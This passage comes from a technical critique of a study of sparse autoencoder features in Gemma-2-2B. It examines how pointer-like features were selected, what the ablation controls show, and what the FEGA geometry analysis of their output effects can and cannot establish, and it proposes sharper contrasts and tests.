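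Hoang and colleagues say that the result applies only to the sets they selected and doesn't show that the whole dictionary divides into pointer-like and value-like regions. Because they selected the two groups by different methods, they are comparing a few features that are almost always active on their task with thousands that often aren't. Some of the difference between the groups' effects on the output may therefore come from how steadily a feature is active rather than what it does.

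A fairer comparison would use one method for both groups. Researchers could apply the 90 per cent rule to prompts like "The city of Paris is located in the country of". If the copying features passed there too, they would not be specific to copying. Alternatively, researchers could train masks on pairs of copying prompts with different answers. That would select the features that determine which word the model copies, which are better candidates for pointers in the strict sense.

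### For and against using only correct answers

The main reason to leave out wrong answers is that the model may not have performed the operation when it gave them. Suppose a model copies on 70 per cent of copying prompts, and a feature is active exactly when it copies. This ideal copying feature would fail the selection rule on the full set of prompts, because it would be active on only 70 per cent of them, but it would pass on the correctly answered prompts alone.

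But a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model performed the operation either. This is a minor problem for copying, since a model has little chance of guessing "enlarged". It is more serious for lookup with two labels. The largest Pythia model, for example, scored 66.9 per cent with ten distractors. If it either found the correct label or guessed blindly between the two, it must have found the label on about 34 per cent of prompts and guessed on the other 66 per cent. Nearly half of its correct answers would have been lucky guesses.

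It isn't clear how often Gemma-2-2B guesses. In *FEGA*, the code for the study, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) generate candidate queries in rounds of 64, up to a limit of 100,000 per family. At that limit, a family could supply its 50 correct answers even if the model were right only once in 2,000 attempts. The settings also allow for a pool of families ten times as large as the number needed. These are upper limits, so the model may have been right far more often than that.

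The more often the model guesses the right label by luck, the more the rule favours features that only signal that a label is due over features that help find it. A feature that helps find the label might be inactive when the model guesses, which could bring it below the 90 per cent threshold, while a feature that only signals that a label is due would be active either way.

The filter may also favour easy prompts. Single-token answers are mostly common words, and words that the model often fails to copy or translate will be underrepresented. We may therefore learn little from the selected features about how the model handles words that were rare in its training data, which it copies least reliably.

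The main drawback of this selection method is that it leaves no failures to compare with. A feature that is active on 95 per cent of correct answers may also be active on 95 per cent of wrong ones. If so, it can't be what distinguishes success from failure, though it might still trigger an attempt at copying that fails for another reason.

### Features that are active almost everywhere

Sun and colleagues studied very active features, called dense or high-frequency features, which could satisfy the rule for reasons unrelated to the task. Layer 12 has some of these features, although Sun and colleagues used a different set of SAEs. Most would not come close to 90 per cent activity on ordinary text, but they could easily do so on the prompts in these experiments.

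One reason is that a feature may track position in the text. A feature that is active on every token after the hundredth might be inactive on much ordinary text, but if the prompts for a task are all about 150 tokens long, it will be active on the last token of every one. Prompts built from a template are similar in length, punctuation and layout, so a feature that responds to any of these can look like a feature for the task.

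Most dense features that are active on more than 30 per cent of tokens have a near-exact opposite in the dictionary. One feature in each pair is active when some quantity is high, and the other when the same quantity is low. If the quantity is high in all the prompts for a task, the first feature will pass the selection rule, whatever the quantity is.

The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that retraining an SAE from a different random starting point gives different individual dense features, though they span the same subspace. If some of the pointer-like features are dense, a new SAE might divide the same activity differently, and it would make more sense to study the dense features as a group than one by one.

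The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a more general reason why such features are hard to tell apart. If two true features always occur together in the data, an SAE can't reliably separate them just by learning to reconstruct activations. The selection rule has a similar problem, because any two features that pass for a task must be active together on at least 80 per cent of its prompts. Their activity on those prompts is therefore little help in working out what each feature does.

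A high overall quality score for an SAE is weak evidence that these features are interpretable. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, warn that the average interpretability of a randomly chosen feature can be misleading, because it barely reflects features that are very active but hard to interpret. They explore weighting each feature by how often it is active. The 90 per cent rule can select exactly the features to which a simple average gives too little weight. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features they found, so features described as "general machinery" are often not yet understood.

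None of this shows that the selected features are dense, and Hoang and colleagues don't report how active those features are on ordinary text. They do find that removing the selected features harms accuracy more than removing other features with similar activity, so the tasks depend on at least some of the selected features. This doesn't show whether those features are specific to the tasks.

### Recurring is not the same as specific

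In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) draw this distinction for circuits, the sets of components that a model relies on for a task. They call a circuit consistent if the same parts recur across examples, and specific if it differs from the circuits for other tasks. The 90 per cent rule tests only for consistency. In experiments on five small language models and six tasks, circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs were highly consistent but hardly specific. For circuits found by one of their two methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit.

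Li and Subramani also repeated the work with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. One task used sentences such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to", where the answer is "Frodo". They found 256 features that were among the most important on at least half of these prompts. Removing all 256 left accuracy at 100 per cent. When they removed the most important features for each prompt, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features encode the prompt's template, while the features that select the name vary between prompts.

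That is close to the worst case for the 90 per cent rule, but the results for other tasks were less discouraging. Removing the recurring features for addition reduced accuracy on addition to zero. On three other tasks, removing the task's own features reduced accuracy by 55 to 72 per cent of its original value. Removing another task's features reduced accuracy on each of the four tasks by only 26 to 31 per cent. Recurring features can therefore be fairly specific to a task.

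Li and Subramani, however, compare each prompt with an altered version that has a different answer, and a feature gets a score only if its activity differs between the two. A feature that is equally strong on all text would therefore score zero, although it would pass the 90 per cent rule that Hoang and colleagues use.

### Contrasts that would sharpen the selection

The simplest improvement would be to compare a feature's activity on the task with its activity on other text:

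$$s_j = P(j \text{ active} \mid \text{task}) - P(j \text{ active} \mid \text{control}).$$

A feature active on 96 per cent of copying prompts and 95 per cent of control texts would score 0.01. One active on 92 per cent of copying prompts and 8 per cent of control texts would score 0.84. Both features pass the current rule. This score and its suggested controls are proposals, and Hoang and colleagues report no results for them.

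A first control is to measure the features' activity on ordinary text. This would identify features that are active almost everywhere, especially if the text were cut to about the length of the prompts. Features that respond to the format would go undetected, since ordinary text rarely looks like a list of translations.

For those, the control has to keep the format and remove the task. In a copying prompt, one could replace the first occurrence of the five repeated words with five other random words. The prompt would have the same length and ending, but the model would have nothing to copy. In a rule-completion prompt, one could remove the demonstrations that link "storpist" to "stopin" and leave the rest. Features that remained active would mark the format or signal that a certain type of word is due. But a trigger might also remain active if the model starts to look for a match and doesn't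 find one.

Wrong answers would help resolve that ambiguity, and they should be easy to get, because the code already generates candidates and discards the ones that Gemma-2-2B gets wrong. Right and wrong answers should be compared within families, so that the demonstrations are the same. Sorting the errors by type would also help. When the model answers with the wrong word from the prompt, it has probably started copying but chosen badly. When it answers with an unrelated word, it may never have started copying. A trigger should be active only in the first case.

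A model with random weights could serve as another control. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on such models and found that in many settings their features scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as the features of trained models. The features from random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens. A model with random weights can't translate, so any of its features that passed the rule on translation prompts could only reflect the text itself, such as the colon at the end. The number that passed would give an idea of how many of the 14 to 27 translation features might also reflect only the text.

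Features can also be selected by their effects instead of their activity. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores a feature by how much strengthening it on a neutral prompt promotes the words that represent a concept, such as "apple". This suits value-like features, but a copying feature has no representative words, and a neutral prompt gives it nothing to copy. For pointer-like features, the score would have to use the correct answer to each prompt instead. Kharlapenko and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from task vectors, which make a model do a task without examples, and looking for the features that compose them.

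Contrasts can also exclude too much. Li and Subramani point out that the parts shared between tasks may be reusable machinery for retrieving and combining information, and that in-context learning may work because the model can apply the same operations everywhere. Ordinary text often repeats names and phrases, so a genuine copying feature might be active on much of it and get a low score. Comparing activation strengths would reduce this risk, since a feature active on all text could still be much stronger when there is something to copy. The present rule counts any strength above zero as active, so it misses that difference.

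## Removing the selected features and measuring accuracy

Hoang and colleagues test whether the model uses the features they selected, since a feature can be active whenever a model copies correctly without contributing to the copying. They remove all the features for a task at once and count how many prompts the model still answers correctly. Accuracy falls for all four tasks with all three kinds of SAE, in one case by 82 percentage points.

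### How the removal works

The removal takes place at the last token of the prompt, in the residual stream after layer 12. Hoang and colleagues encode the activation $h$ with the SAE, set the strengths of the selected features to zero and decode the result. They then add back the reconstruction error $h - \bar{h}$, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to capture, and let the remaining layers run on the sum. If $S$ is the set of selected features, the new activation is

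$$h' = \Big(\bar{h} - \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j\Big) + (h - \bar{h}) = h - \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j.$$

The reconstruction cancels out, so the procedure subtracts the selected features' contributions from the original activation. If no features are selected, the activation doesn't change and the model gives its usual answers. Without the error term, the model would run on an imperfect copy of its activation and might get some prompts wrong even with no features removed. Those mistakes would then be wrongly attributed to removing the features.

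Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, also keep the error. They point out that it can affect the model's behaviour, and that keeping it lets comparisons between SAEs start from the same activation. A shared starting activation matters here because the three SAEs make different errors.

If the SAE missed some of the information that the model uses for copying, the correction leaves that information in the stream. The selected features also remain in place at all earlier tokens, where attention heads in later layers can still read them. The experiment may therefore underestimate how much the model depends on what these features represent.

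### Results and controls

For comparison, Hoang and colleagues remove 20 control sets of features for each task and SAE. Each control set has as many features as the selected set, and they are active about as often and, on average, about as strongly. The table gives four of the twelve results, as percentages of correct answers. The number after ± is the standard deviation across the 20 control sets.

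| Task | SAE | Features removed | Accuracy without selected set | Accuracy without control set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | ReLU | 5 | 95.7 | 98.3 ± 0.4 |
| Copying | TopK | 5 | 65.1 | 95.7 ± 1.1 |
| Word Content (lookup) | TopK | 9 | 18.4 | 93.6 ± 4.0 |
| PrOntoQA (rule completion) | Matryoshka Batch TopK | 20 | 17.9 | 92.1 ± 4.6 |

Accuracy starts at 100 per cent because the researchers use only prompts that the model answers correctly. Any disturbance can therefore only lower it, and even removing the control sets lowers it by up to 8 percentage points. The initial accuracy also doesn't show how far the right word led the next most likely word on each prompt. A small disturbance can overturn a lead of 0.2 logits but not a lead of 5. Accuracy falls more on lookup than on copying, but this may partly reflect narrower leads, so it doesn't show that lookup depends more on its selected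 features.

In all twelve cases, the paper's means and standard deviations put accuracy without the selected set more than four standard deviations below the controls' average. The paper's p-values for the controls can't be used to tell whether the selected sets matter more. They are close to the values one gets by testing whether removing the control sets lowers accuracy from 100 per cent.

The strength of this comparison depends on how well the controls match the selected features, and an equal match may not exist. Most features that are active on 90 per cent of the prompts may have already been selected, leaving as possible controls only those that failed the condition on prompt families. This is an inference from the selection rule, since the paper gives no figures for how close the matches are.

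If the control features are active less often than the selected ones, removing them would seem less harmful than it should, because setting a feature to zero does nothing on prompts where it was already inactive. Suppose the five selected features are each active on 98 per cent of prompts, and five control features on 70 per cent. The researchers then remove an average of 4.9 contributions per prompt for the selected features and 3.5 for the controls. If few features are active about as often as the selected ones, the 20 control sets must also share many features, and the standard deviations will understate the uncertainty.

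An imperfect match between the selected features and the controls could easily explain the result for copying with the ReLU SAE, where removing the selected features lowers accuracy by 4.3 points and removing the controls lowers it by 1.7. It's a much less likely explanation for lookup with the TopK SAE, where the drops are 81.6 and 6.4 points. For a mismatch to explain that gap, the selected features would have to be far more active than the controls, or accuracy would have to fall suddenly once the disturbance passed a certain size.

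In the two copying results, the fall in accuracy also depends heavily on the SAE. It is eight times as large with the TopK SAE, although the model, layer, task and number of features are the same. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, found a similar dependence for features that respond to a single word. When they removed features for the same words from different SAEs of the same Gemma models, the effects differed. Other features often compensated for the removal. In Gemma-2-2B, after about 70 per cent of the removals, the word's rank among the predictions read off at that layer was at most twice its earlier value.

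The small fall with the ReLU SAE is thus weak evidence that the model can copy without the information in those five features, because the same information may be present in other features or in the reconstruction error. Similarly, *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing the direction used by a probe (a simple classifier trained to read information from activations) does not remove the information the probe read, so the resulting number can't show whether the model needs that information.

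### Do the effects add up?

A joint ablation gives one accuracy figure for the whole set of features. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show every feature is necessary. The drop in accuracy could come from one important feature, from many small contributions, or from features that can substitute for each other, so that removing any one of them does little harm.

Ma and colleagues studied how such effects combine. For each prompt, they take the 16 most active features at one token and randomly remove each one with a 50% chance. One of their six tasks is simple copying, with prompts that repeat names. They use a difference in logits as a measure of how strongly the model favours the right name.

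Sixteen features allow 65,536 combinations. The researchers try 384 of them, use 256 to fit a formula and test its predictions on the other 128. If $K$ is the set of features they keep, the simplest formula for the logit difference $g$ is

$$g(K) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in K} \theta_i.$$

In the first formula, each feature makes a fixed contribution $\theta_i$, regardless of which other features are kept. The second formula adds a term $\theta_{ij}$ for every pair of features that are both kept, so one feature's contribution can depend on another's. The first formula has 17 parameters to fit and the second has 137.

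For simple copying, the individual contributions explained most of the variation. They left a median of 3.7 per cent unexplained in Gemma-3 4B, 2.0 per cent in Mistral-7B and 4.5 per cent in Llama-3.1 8B. Pairs accounted for about 79 per cent of the remainder in Mistral. Without pairs, the formula wrongly predicted whether a combination of removals would raise or lower the score in 4.5 to 8.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Including pairs roughly halved these errors.

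The researchers also divided the same 16 contributions into random mixtures that added up to the same total. For copying, these mixtures left two to three times as much variation unexplained as the SAE features did. So the good fit doesn't depend only on which part of the activation they disturbed, and SAE features are comparatively good units for adding up effects.

These results come from fairly late layers, and effects usually add up less well in earlier layers, where more processing follows. For copying in Mistral, the unexplained share was 17.7 per cent at layer 8 and 2.0 per cent at layer 24. In Gemma-3 1B, it was 15.4 per cent at layer 7 and 3.0 per cent at layer 17. That model has 26 layers, as does Gemma-2-2B, which Hoang and colleagues use. The effects at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B may add up about as well, though Ma and colleagues didn't test it.

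A joint ablation removes all 16 features, which is also more extreme than most of the researchers' combinations. About 98 per cent of combinations remove between 4 and 12. A formula that predicts typical combinations well may fail for the joint ablation. Two other results suggest that larger interventions are harder to predict. At layer 17 of Gemma-3 1B, the unexplained share for copying rose from 2.1 per cent with six features to 3.2 per cent with twenty. And when the researchers removed only half of each contribution, the sum of the individual effects was usually closer to the combined effect.

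Even if the features' effects on logits were additive, their effects on accuracy would not be. Suppose the right word leads by 3 logits and each of five features contributes 1 logit to its lead. Removing any one or two of them leaves the answer unchanged, but removing all five makes it wrong. Removing all five would give the same result if one feature contributed all 5 logits and the others contributed nothing.

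Ma and colleagues measured accuracy in one experiment, although they added features at several layers rather than removing them at one. They added 16 features to Llama-3.1 8B in different combinations and recorded its accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. The features' individual effects left 64 per cent of the variation unexplained, and including the effects of pairs reduced this to 39 per cent. It would therefore be risky to assume that removing the whole set would lower accuracy by the sum of the falls from removing each feature alone.

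The smallest sets are small enough to test every combination of features, since five copying features have only 32 combinations and nine lookup features have 512. Recording both accuracy and the right word's lead over other words for each combination would show which features matter and which can replace each other.

### Damage to the task and damage in general

Hoang and colleagues say the selected sets make a "specific causal contribution" to the tasks. Their experiment supports this in that most of these sets lower accuracy much more than the control sets do when removed. It doesn't show that removing a set harms only its own task, because they report no test of the effect on other tasks or on ordinary text. Removing a feature that helps the model predict almost anything would also lower accuracy on copying.

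One possible cause is that the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer processes it, so removing a large contribution makes everything else relatively larger. Sun and colleagues found a pair of very active features near the end of Gemma 2 2B whose removal changed how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. The effect became much smaller when they held the scaling fixed. Removing a feature can therefore disturb a model's predictions in general, even if the feature is unrelated to the task.

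The overlap between the TopK sets for copying and lookup provides some indirect evidence on specificity. The two sets share four features, and the copying set has only one other. Removing the copying set lowers copying accuracy by 35 points, so the shared features must matter for copying unless the one unshared feature causes most of that drop. The shared features may well matter for lookup too, though the five other features in the lookup set could be responsible for the drop in lookup accuracy. If the shared features matter for both tasks, they could support an operation common to the two or do something much more general.

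Two other studies use designs that could help separate these possibilities. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) removes the components that a model uses for a particular fact in a particular task. The model then does worse on that fact in that task, but performs almost normally on the same fact in other tasks and on other facts in the same task. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) removes features thought to detect ungrammatical sentences, and requires that the removal have little effect on well-formed ones. An equivalent test for copying would remove each set of features and measure the effect on all four tasks and on ordinary text that doesn't repeat itself.

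Li and Subramani compared tasks this way in Gemma-2-2B and found that their feature sets were partly specific to some of the tasks, including a multiple-choice test called CopyColors. But they selected features by a different method, so their result may not hold for Hoang and colleagues' sets.

### What the wrong answers could reveal

The lookup result gives a clue to what the model has lost, though a fall in accuracy alone doesn't show this. Accuracy is 18.4 per cent with the TopK set removed. If there are two labels, as in the printed example, guessing between them would give about 50 per cent. So if the model guesses at random whenever it gives a label, it must be giving some other word on about 63 per cent of the prompts.

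Removing the features therefore seems to do more than erase a reference to the right label. It probably also stops the model from recognising that a label should come next, which would make sense if the set included triggers or markers of the format. General damage could have the same effect. The model might also be choosing the wrong label systematically, but that seems less likely. Hoang and colleagues report only accuracy, which can't distinguish between these cases. Sorting the wrong answers by type would help here too.

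Changing the features' strengths without setting them to zero would test more directly for a reference. Zero is an unusual strength for a feature that is active on nearly every prompt of a task, so zeroing it might itself disrupt the model's computation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses resample ablation, which replaces a feature's strength with values drawn from its normal range, to check whether zeroing a feature had caused instability in its results.

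Researchers could replace the copying features' strengths with those from other copying prompts. If the features only signal that the model should copy, this should have little effect on accuracy, because the signal would still be there. If their strengths encode which word to copy, the model should often copy the wrong one.

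## Comparing a feature's effect on the output across prompts

Accuracy measures whether the model still ranks the right word first after a feature is removed, but the removal also changes the logits of all the other tokens in the vocabulary, which has about 256,000 tokens in Gemma-2-2B. A feature might raise the logit of "France" on every prompt, raise the logit of whichever word the prompt calls for, or shift thousands of logits slightly in no obvious pattern. To tell such cases apart, Hoang and colleagues developed Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), which removes one feature at a time and compares the effects across prompts.

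They find that pointer-like features almost never push the output in one stable direction, and their numbers support this well. Only about a third of the pointer-like features they analysed have diffuse effects, though they describe these features' effects as predominantly diffuse.

### From removals to a ray score

For each feature $j$, the researchers take up to 64 prompts on which it is active. On every prompt $c$ they run the second half of the model twice, once on the full SAE reconstruction $\bar h^{(c)}$ and once on the reconstruction without the feature, $\hat h_j^{(c)}$. The difference between the two sets of logits is the removal effect:

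$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi^{(c)}\big(\hat h_j^{(c)}\big) - \phi^{(c)}\big(\bar h^{(c)}\big).$$

Here $\phi^{(c)}$ is the part of the model after layer 12, which maps an activation at the last token of prompt $c$ to logits. The effect has one number per vocabulary token. A negative number means that removing the feature lowered that token's logit, so the feature had been raising it.

The researchers then scale each effect to length one, so that only its direction counts, and compare every pair of prompts:

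$$v_i = \frac{\Delta_j^{(c_i)}}{\|\Delta_j^{(c_i)}\|}, \qquad K_{ik} = v_i \cdot v_k.$$

An entry of 1 in the similarity matrix $K$ means that the effects on two prompts have the same direction. An entry of 0 means that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they are opposite. With $n$ prompts, the directed-ray score is the average over all pairs of different prompts:

$$C_{\text{ray}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} K_{ik}.$$

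Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, "France", "Japan" and "Peru". A feature that always supports "France" might have the removal effect $(-2, 1, 1)$ on every prompt, which lowers "France" and raises the other two. The similarities and the ray score are then all 1. The score would still be 1 if the effect were ten times as large on some prompts as on others.

Now take a perfect copier, which supports whichever word the prompt calls for. On three prompts with different answers, its removal effects are $(-2, 1, 1)$, $(1, -2, 1)$ and $(1, 1, -2)$. Any two of these have a dot product of −3, and each has a squared length of 6, so

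$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The copier does the same job perfectly on all three prompts, but its ray score is −0.5, the lowest possible score for three prompts.

With a larger vocabulary, the effects on prompts with different answers are almost perpendicular rather than opposed. If there are $V$ words, and removing the copier lowers the right word's score by $V-1$ and raises each of the others by 1, the similarity between the effects on two such prompts is $-1/(V-1)$. For 256,000 words that is −0.000004, about what it would be if the feature pushed in a random direction on each prompt.

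The score also gives every token equal weight, so tiny changes across the vocabulary can outweigh a large change to the answer. For example, removing a copier might lower the right word's logit by 5 and also lower every logit by 0.02. The uniform drop hardly affects the model's predictions, because probabilities depend on differences between logits. But over 256,000 tokens, the drop is a vector of length about 10, twice that of the change to the right word. Because it is the same on every prompt, it would raise the copier's ray score from about 0 to 0.80. Such uniform shifts make rays more common, so they can't explain why Hoang and colleagues find so few.

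### Patterns other than a ray

Since a low ray score can have several causes, the researchers also test for other patterns. They require at least eight prompts on which the feature has a measurable effect, and they exclude a feature if it has almost no effect on more than 30 per cent of its prompts. They then apply five tests in a fixed order and label the feature according to the first one it passes.

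| Test, in order | Pattern | Main thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Directed ray | The effects all point the same way | Ray score of at least 0.80 |
| Axis | The effects lie along one line but point both ways | One direction accounts for at least 80 per cent of the total, with at least 15 per cent of prompts on each side |
| Mixture | The effects form two to four groups, each with its own direction | Ray score of at least 0.70 within each group, and at least 10 per cent of the effects in each |
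| Span | The effects fill a space of 2, 3, 4 or 8 dimensions | These dimensions account for at least 90 per cent of the total |
| Residual | The effects differ from their average in only 2, 3 or 4 dimensions | These dimensions account for at least 80 per cent of the differences |

The order puts specific patterns before general ones. A ray is also a one-dimensional space, for example, but calling it a ray is more informative.

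The percentages for the axis and span tests come from the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$ of $K$, which measure how much of the effects' total squared length lies along each of the best-fitting perpendicular directions. The share that $k$ directions account for is

$$S^{(k)} = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_n}.$$

The span test requires a high combined share, but it also has thresholds to exclude cases where the second dimension contributes little. For example, a feature fails if one direction accounts for 91 per cent and another for 8 per cent, even though together they reach 99 per cent. The residual test covers features with a reliable average effect and some orderly variation around it. A feature might always support "France", for instance, and also affect the names of languages differently depending on the prompt's phrasing. The test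 applies only if at least 10 per cent of the total remains after the researchers subtract the average.

Features that fail all five tests can still get a looser label. The most common is "unresolved high-dimensional or diffuse", for effects that spread over many dimensions. A feature that fits none of the looser labels has "undefined geometry". Its effects are apparently too scattered for the orderly labels but not scattered enough to count as diffuse.

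These labels depend on the prompts as well as the feature. If the toy copier ran on 60 prompts with only three possible answers, its effects would form three tight groups, the pattern the mixture test detects. If every prompt had a different answer, the same copier would look diffuse. The copying task uses random words, so nearly every prompt has its own answer, and a real copying feature is very unlikely to get any label other than diffuse or undefined.

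### What the labels show

Hoang and colleagues analyse 239 pointer-like entries from the four tasks and three SAEs, counting a feature once for each task in which they selected it. They compare these with the country features, which they selected by swapping feature strengths between cities. Of the 19,382 country features, 8,750 had too few measurable effects, leaving 10,632.

| Label | Pointer-like | Value-like |
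|---|---|---|
| Undefined | 159 | 5,960 |
| Diffuse or unresolved | 74 | 2,589 |
| Low-dimensional (including residual patterns) | 3 | 2,032 |
| Directed ray | 3 | 25 |
| Axis or mixture | 0 | 26 |
| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

The claim that pointer-like effects are mostly diffuse applies to the 80 entries with a mapped label, which is any label other than "undefined". Of those, 74 (92.5 per cent) are diffuse. Hoang and colleagues say in their limitations that their claims about mapped features don't extend to unmapped ones, but the paper's abstract omits this qualification. Two thirds of the pointer-like entries have no mapped label, and including them changes the comparison considerably.

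| SAE | Pointer-like, mapped only | Value-like, mapped only | Pointer-like, all | Value-like, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 97% | 63% | 21% | 24% |
| TopK | 90% | 38% | 38% | 24% |
| Matryoshka Batch TopK | 90% | 46% | 48% | 26% |
| All three | 92.5% | 55% | 31% | 24% |

Among mapped features, pointer-like effects are diffuse far more often than value-like ones with every SAE. Counting the undefined features too shrinks the gap from 37 percentage points to 7. With these included, the pointer-like share is slightly lower than the value-like share for the ReLU SAE, which supplies more than half of the pointer-like entries. The gap remains sizeable for the Matryoshka SAE, but its 54 entries count several features more than once.

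The two groups differ much more in low-dimensional structure. About 19 per cent of the value-like features have it, but only three pointer-like entries do. If the pointer-like entries had it as often as the value-like features of the same SAE, about 53 of them would have it. The difference is too large to be chance, but it may partly come from the number of prompts behind each label.

To see why, suppose a feature has eight prompts and its effects on them are mutually perpendicular. These effects are as scattered as eight effects can be, but they fit perfectly into eight dimensions, so the feature passes the span test at every published threshold. With 64 perpendicular effects, eight dimensions would account for only 12.5 per cent of the total. Pointer-like features are active on at least 90 per cent of their task's 50,000 prompts, so they can easily supply the full 64. Many country features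 are rarely active, and since so many had fewer than eight prompts, others probably only just reached eight.

Hoang and colleagues mark orderly patterns based on fewer than 32 prompts as exploratory but still count them in the totals. More than two thirds of the value-like features with low-dimensional structure span three, four or eight dimensions. Repeating the analysis with equal numbers of prompts for both groups would show how much of the difference is real.

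Rays are rare in both groups, making up 1.3 per cent of the pointer-like entries and 0.2 per cent of the value-like features, but three entries are too few to support any conclusion. Two of the three come from the Matryoshka SAE, one from the lookup task and one from rule completion. These two may be the same feature, since the sets for those tasks share eight features.

The scarcity of rays is more surprising for the country features, because we might expect a feature that stands for France to support "France" every time. Hoang and colleagues suggest that the effect of removing it depends on how the prompt is phrased. In one sentence, removing it might raise the scores of other countries' names. In another, it might raise the score of a language such as "Spanish" or change the grammar of the continuation.

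Some of the scatter in both groups may be numerical noise. Scaling every effect to length one gives a negligible effect the same influence as a large one. The researchers keep any effect longer than $10^{-12}$, but when they checked their calculations they ran the model in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. If a feature is barely active on a prompt, the two runs may differ mainly in how their numbers are rounded, and there is no reason to expect rounding errors to be consistent across prompts. FEGA flags features whose effects vary greatly in size, but the flag doesn't change the label. A higher cutoff would show whether many features get their label because of effects too small to matter.

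### Why diffuse effects are weak evidence of copying

Hoang and colleagues point out that a feature that supports copying or translation should have diffuse effects, because the right word changes from prompt to prompt. The toy copier confirms this reasoning, but many features unrelated to copying would also have diffuse effects.

For comparison, Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured how consistently ordinary features change the output across passages. Duan sampled 300 features in each of four models, excluding those that were almost never or almost always active, and added them one at a time at the last token of Wikipedia passages. For each feature, Duan compared the change in logits on each passage with the feature's average change. The mean cosine similarity was between 0.54 and 0.61 in GPT-2-small, depending on the group of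 features, and between 0.80 and 0.88 in Pythia-70M. In Gemma-2-2B, at the same layer that Hoang and colleagues study, it was only 0.07 to 0.10.

Even that low figure overstates the agreement, because each effect is included in the average it is compared with. Duan used 256 passages in this test, and with that many, unrelated effects of equal length would have a similarity to their average of $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 0.06. The effects of ordinary features at this layer therefore vary across passages nearly as much as unrelated effects would, so a similarly low score would not distinguish pointer-like features from ordinary ones.

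Numerical noise is a concern here too, because Duan added each feature at a strength of only 1. The resulting effects had an average length of about 34, or roughly 0.07 logits per token across the whole vocabulary. Duan also used a different SAE, with about 16,000 features. Still, Duan's passages involved no copying task, so the result makes it risky to explain diffuse effects by the changing answers of such a task.

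A general-purpose feature that does the same job on every prompt, and doesn't copy, could produce the same pattern. For example, removing a feature that adjusts the model's confidence would change the lead of whichever word the model ranks first, and on copying prompts that word is different each time. The pair of features that Sun and colleagues found near the end of Gemma 2 2B seems to work this way, since removing it made the model more confident. Similarly, a feature for position in the text might change how later attention heads distribute their attention, with effects that depend on what the text contains.

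The results count against the simple alternative that these features mark the format of the prompt and directly raise the same class of words each time, such as plain words rather than punctuation. Removing such a feature would lower those words on every prompt, so it would have a high ray score. Only three of the 239 entries are rays, so few of the selected features can work this way. A format marker that acts by changing what later layers do could still have scattered effects.

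### Measuring each effect against the prompt's own answer

FEGA compares the effect on one prompt with the effect on another. A copier's effects have something in common, but it becomes visible only when each is compared with the answer to its own prompt. Let $y_c$ be the right answer to prompt $c$, and let $W_c$ be a set of comparison words, such as the answers to other prompts in the same task. A feature's support for the right answer is then

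$$r_j^{(c)} = \frac{1}{|W_c|}\sum_{w \in W_c} \Delta_{j,w}^{(c)} \;-\; \Delta_{j,y_c}^{(c)},$$

which is positive if removing the feature lowers the right answer more than it lowers the comparison words. For the toy copier it is $1 - (-2) = 3$ on all three prompts, although the ray score is −0.5. A uniform shift in the logits cancels out.

This test is a proposal, and Hoang and colleagues report no similar one. It would take little compute, because they already store each effect in a compressed form, and a single multiplication gives the change in any word's logit. The table shows how the test would separate features that FEGA alone can fail to distinguish.

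| What the feature does | Ray score | Support for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always supports "France" | Near 1 | High only when the answer is "France" |
| Supports the word to be copied | Near 0 | High on every copying prompt |
| Raises all plain words equally | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Strengthens whichever word is ahead | Probably low | High when the model is right, negative when it is wrong |
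| Has effects unrelated to the answer | Near 0 | Varies around 0 |

Sun and colleagues successfully judged the effects of features they liken to registers against the content of each prompt, but they had to use a language model as the judge. In the copying task, the right answer is a known word, so subtraction is enough to measure the effect.

The main difficulty is telling copying features apart from features that raise the model's confidence in its top prediction. Gemma-2-2B answers every prompt in these experiments correctly, so its top prediction is always the right answer, and both kinds of feature support it. Prompts that the model gets wrong would separate the two. If the text calls for "enlarged" but the model predicts "dispute", a confidence feature would support "dispute", whereas a copying feature should still support "enlarged" if it is active at all.

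The lookup task allows a related test with FEGA itself. A prompt family may have just two labels, such as "find" and "our". A feature that helps retrieve the right label should support "find" on some prompts and "our" on others, so its effects should lie along one line, in opposite directions. FEGA would label this feature an axis. Mixing families with different labels hides this pattern, but each family has 50 prompts, more than enough to analyse it separately.

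The test could show that a feature consistently supports the right answer, and so that its scattered effects serve the task, which the present results don't establish. But it couldn't show that the feature encodes where to look, because a feature might only trigger copying while other parts of the model identify the word. Removing that feature would lower the right word's score just as removing a reference would.

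### One layer, and the evidence from steering

Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one model, one layer and one size of SAE, with at most 64 artificial prompts per feature. They also measure effects only at the final logits, after about half of the model's layers have processed the change. Since a feature's direction at layer 12 is fixed, all the scatter arises in later layers, and they suggest repeating the analysis at successive layers to find out where.

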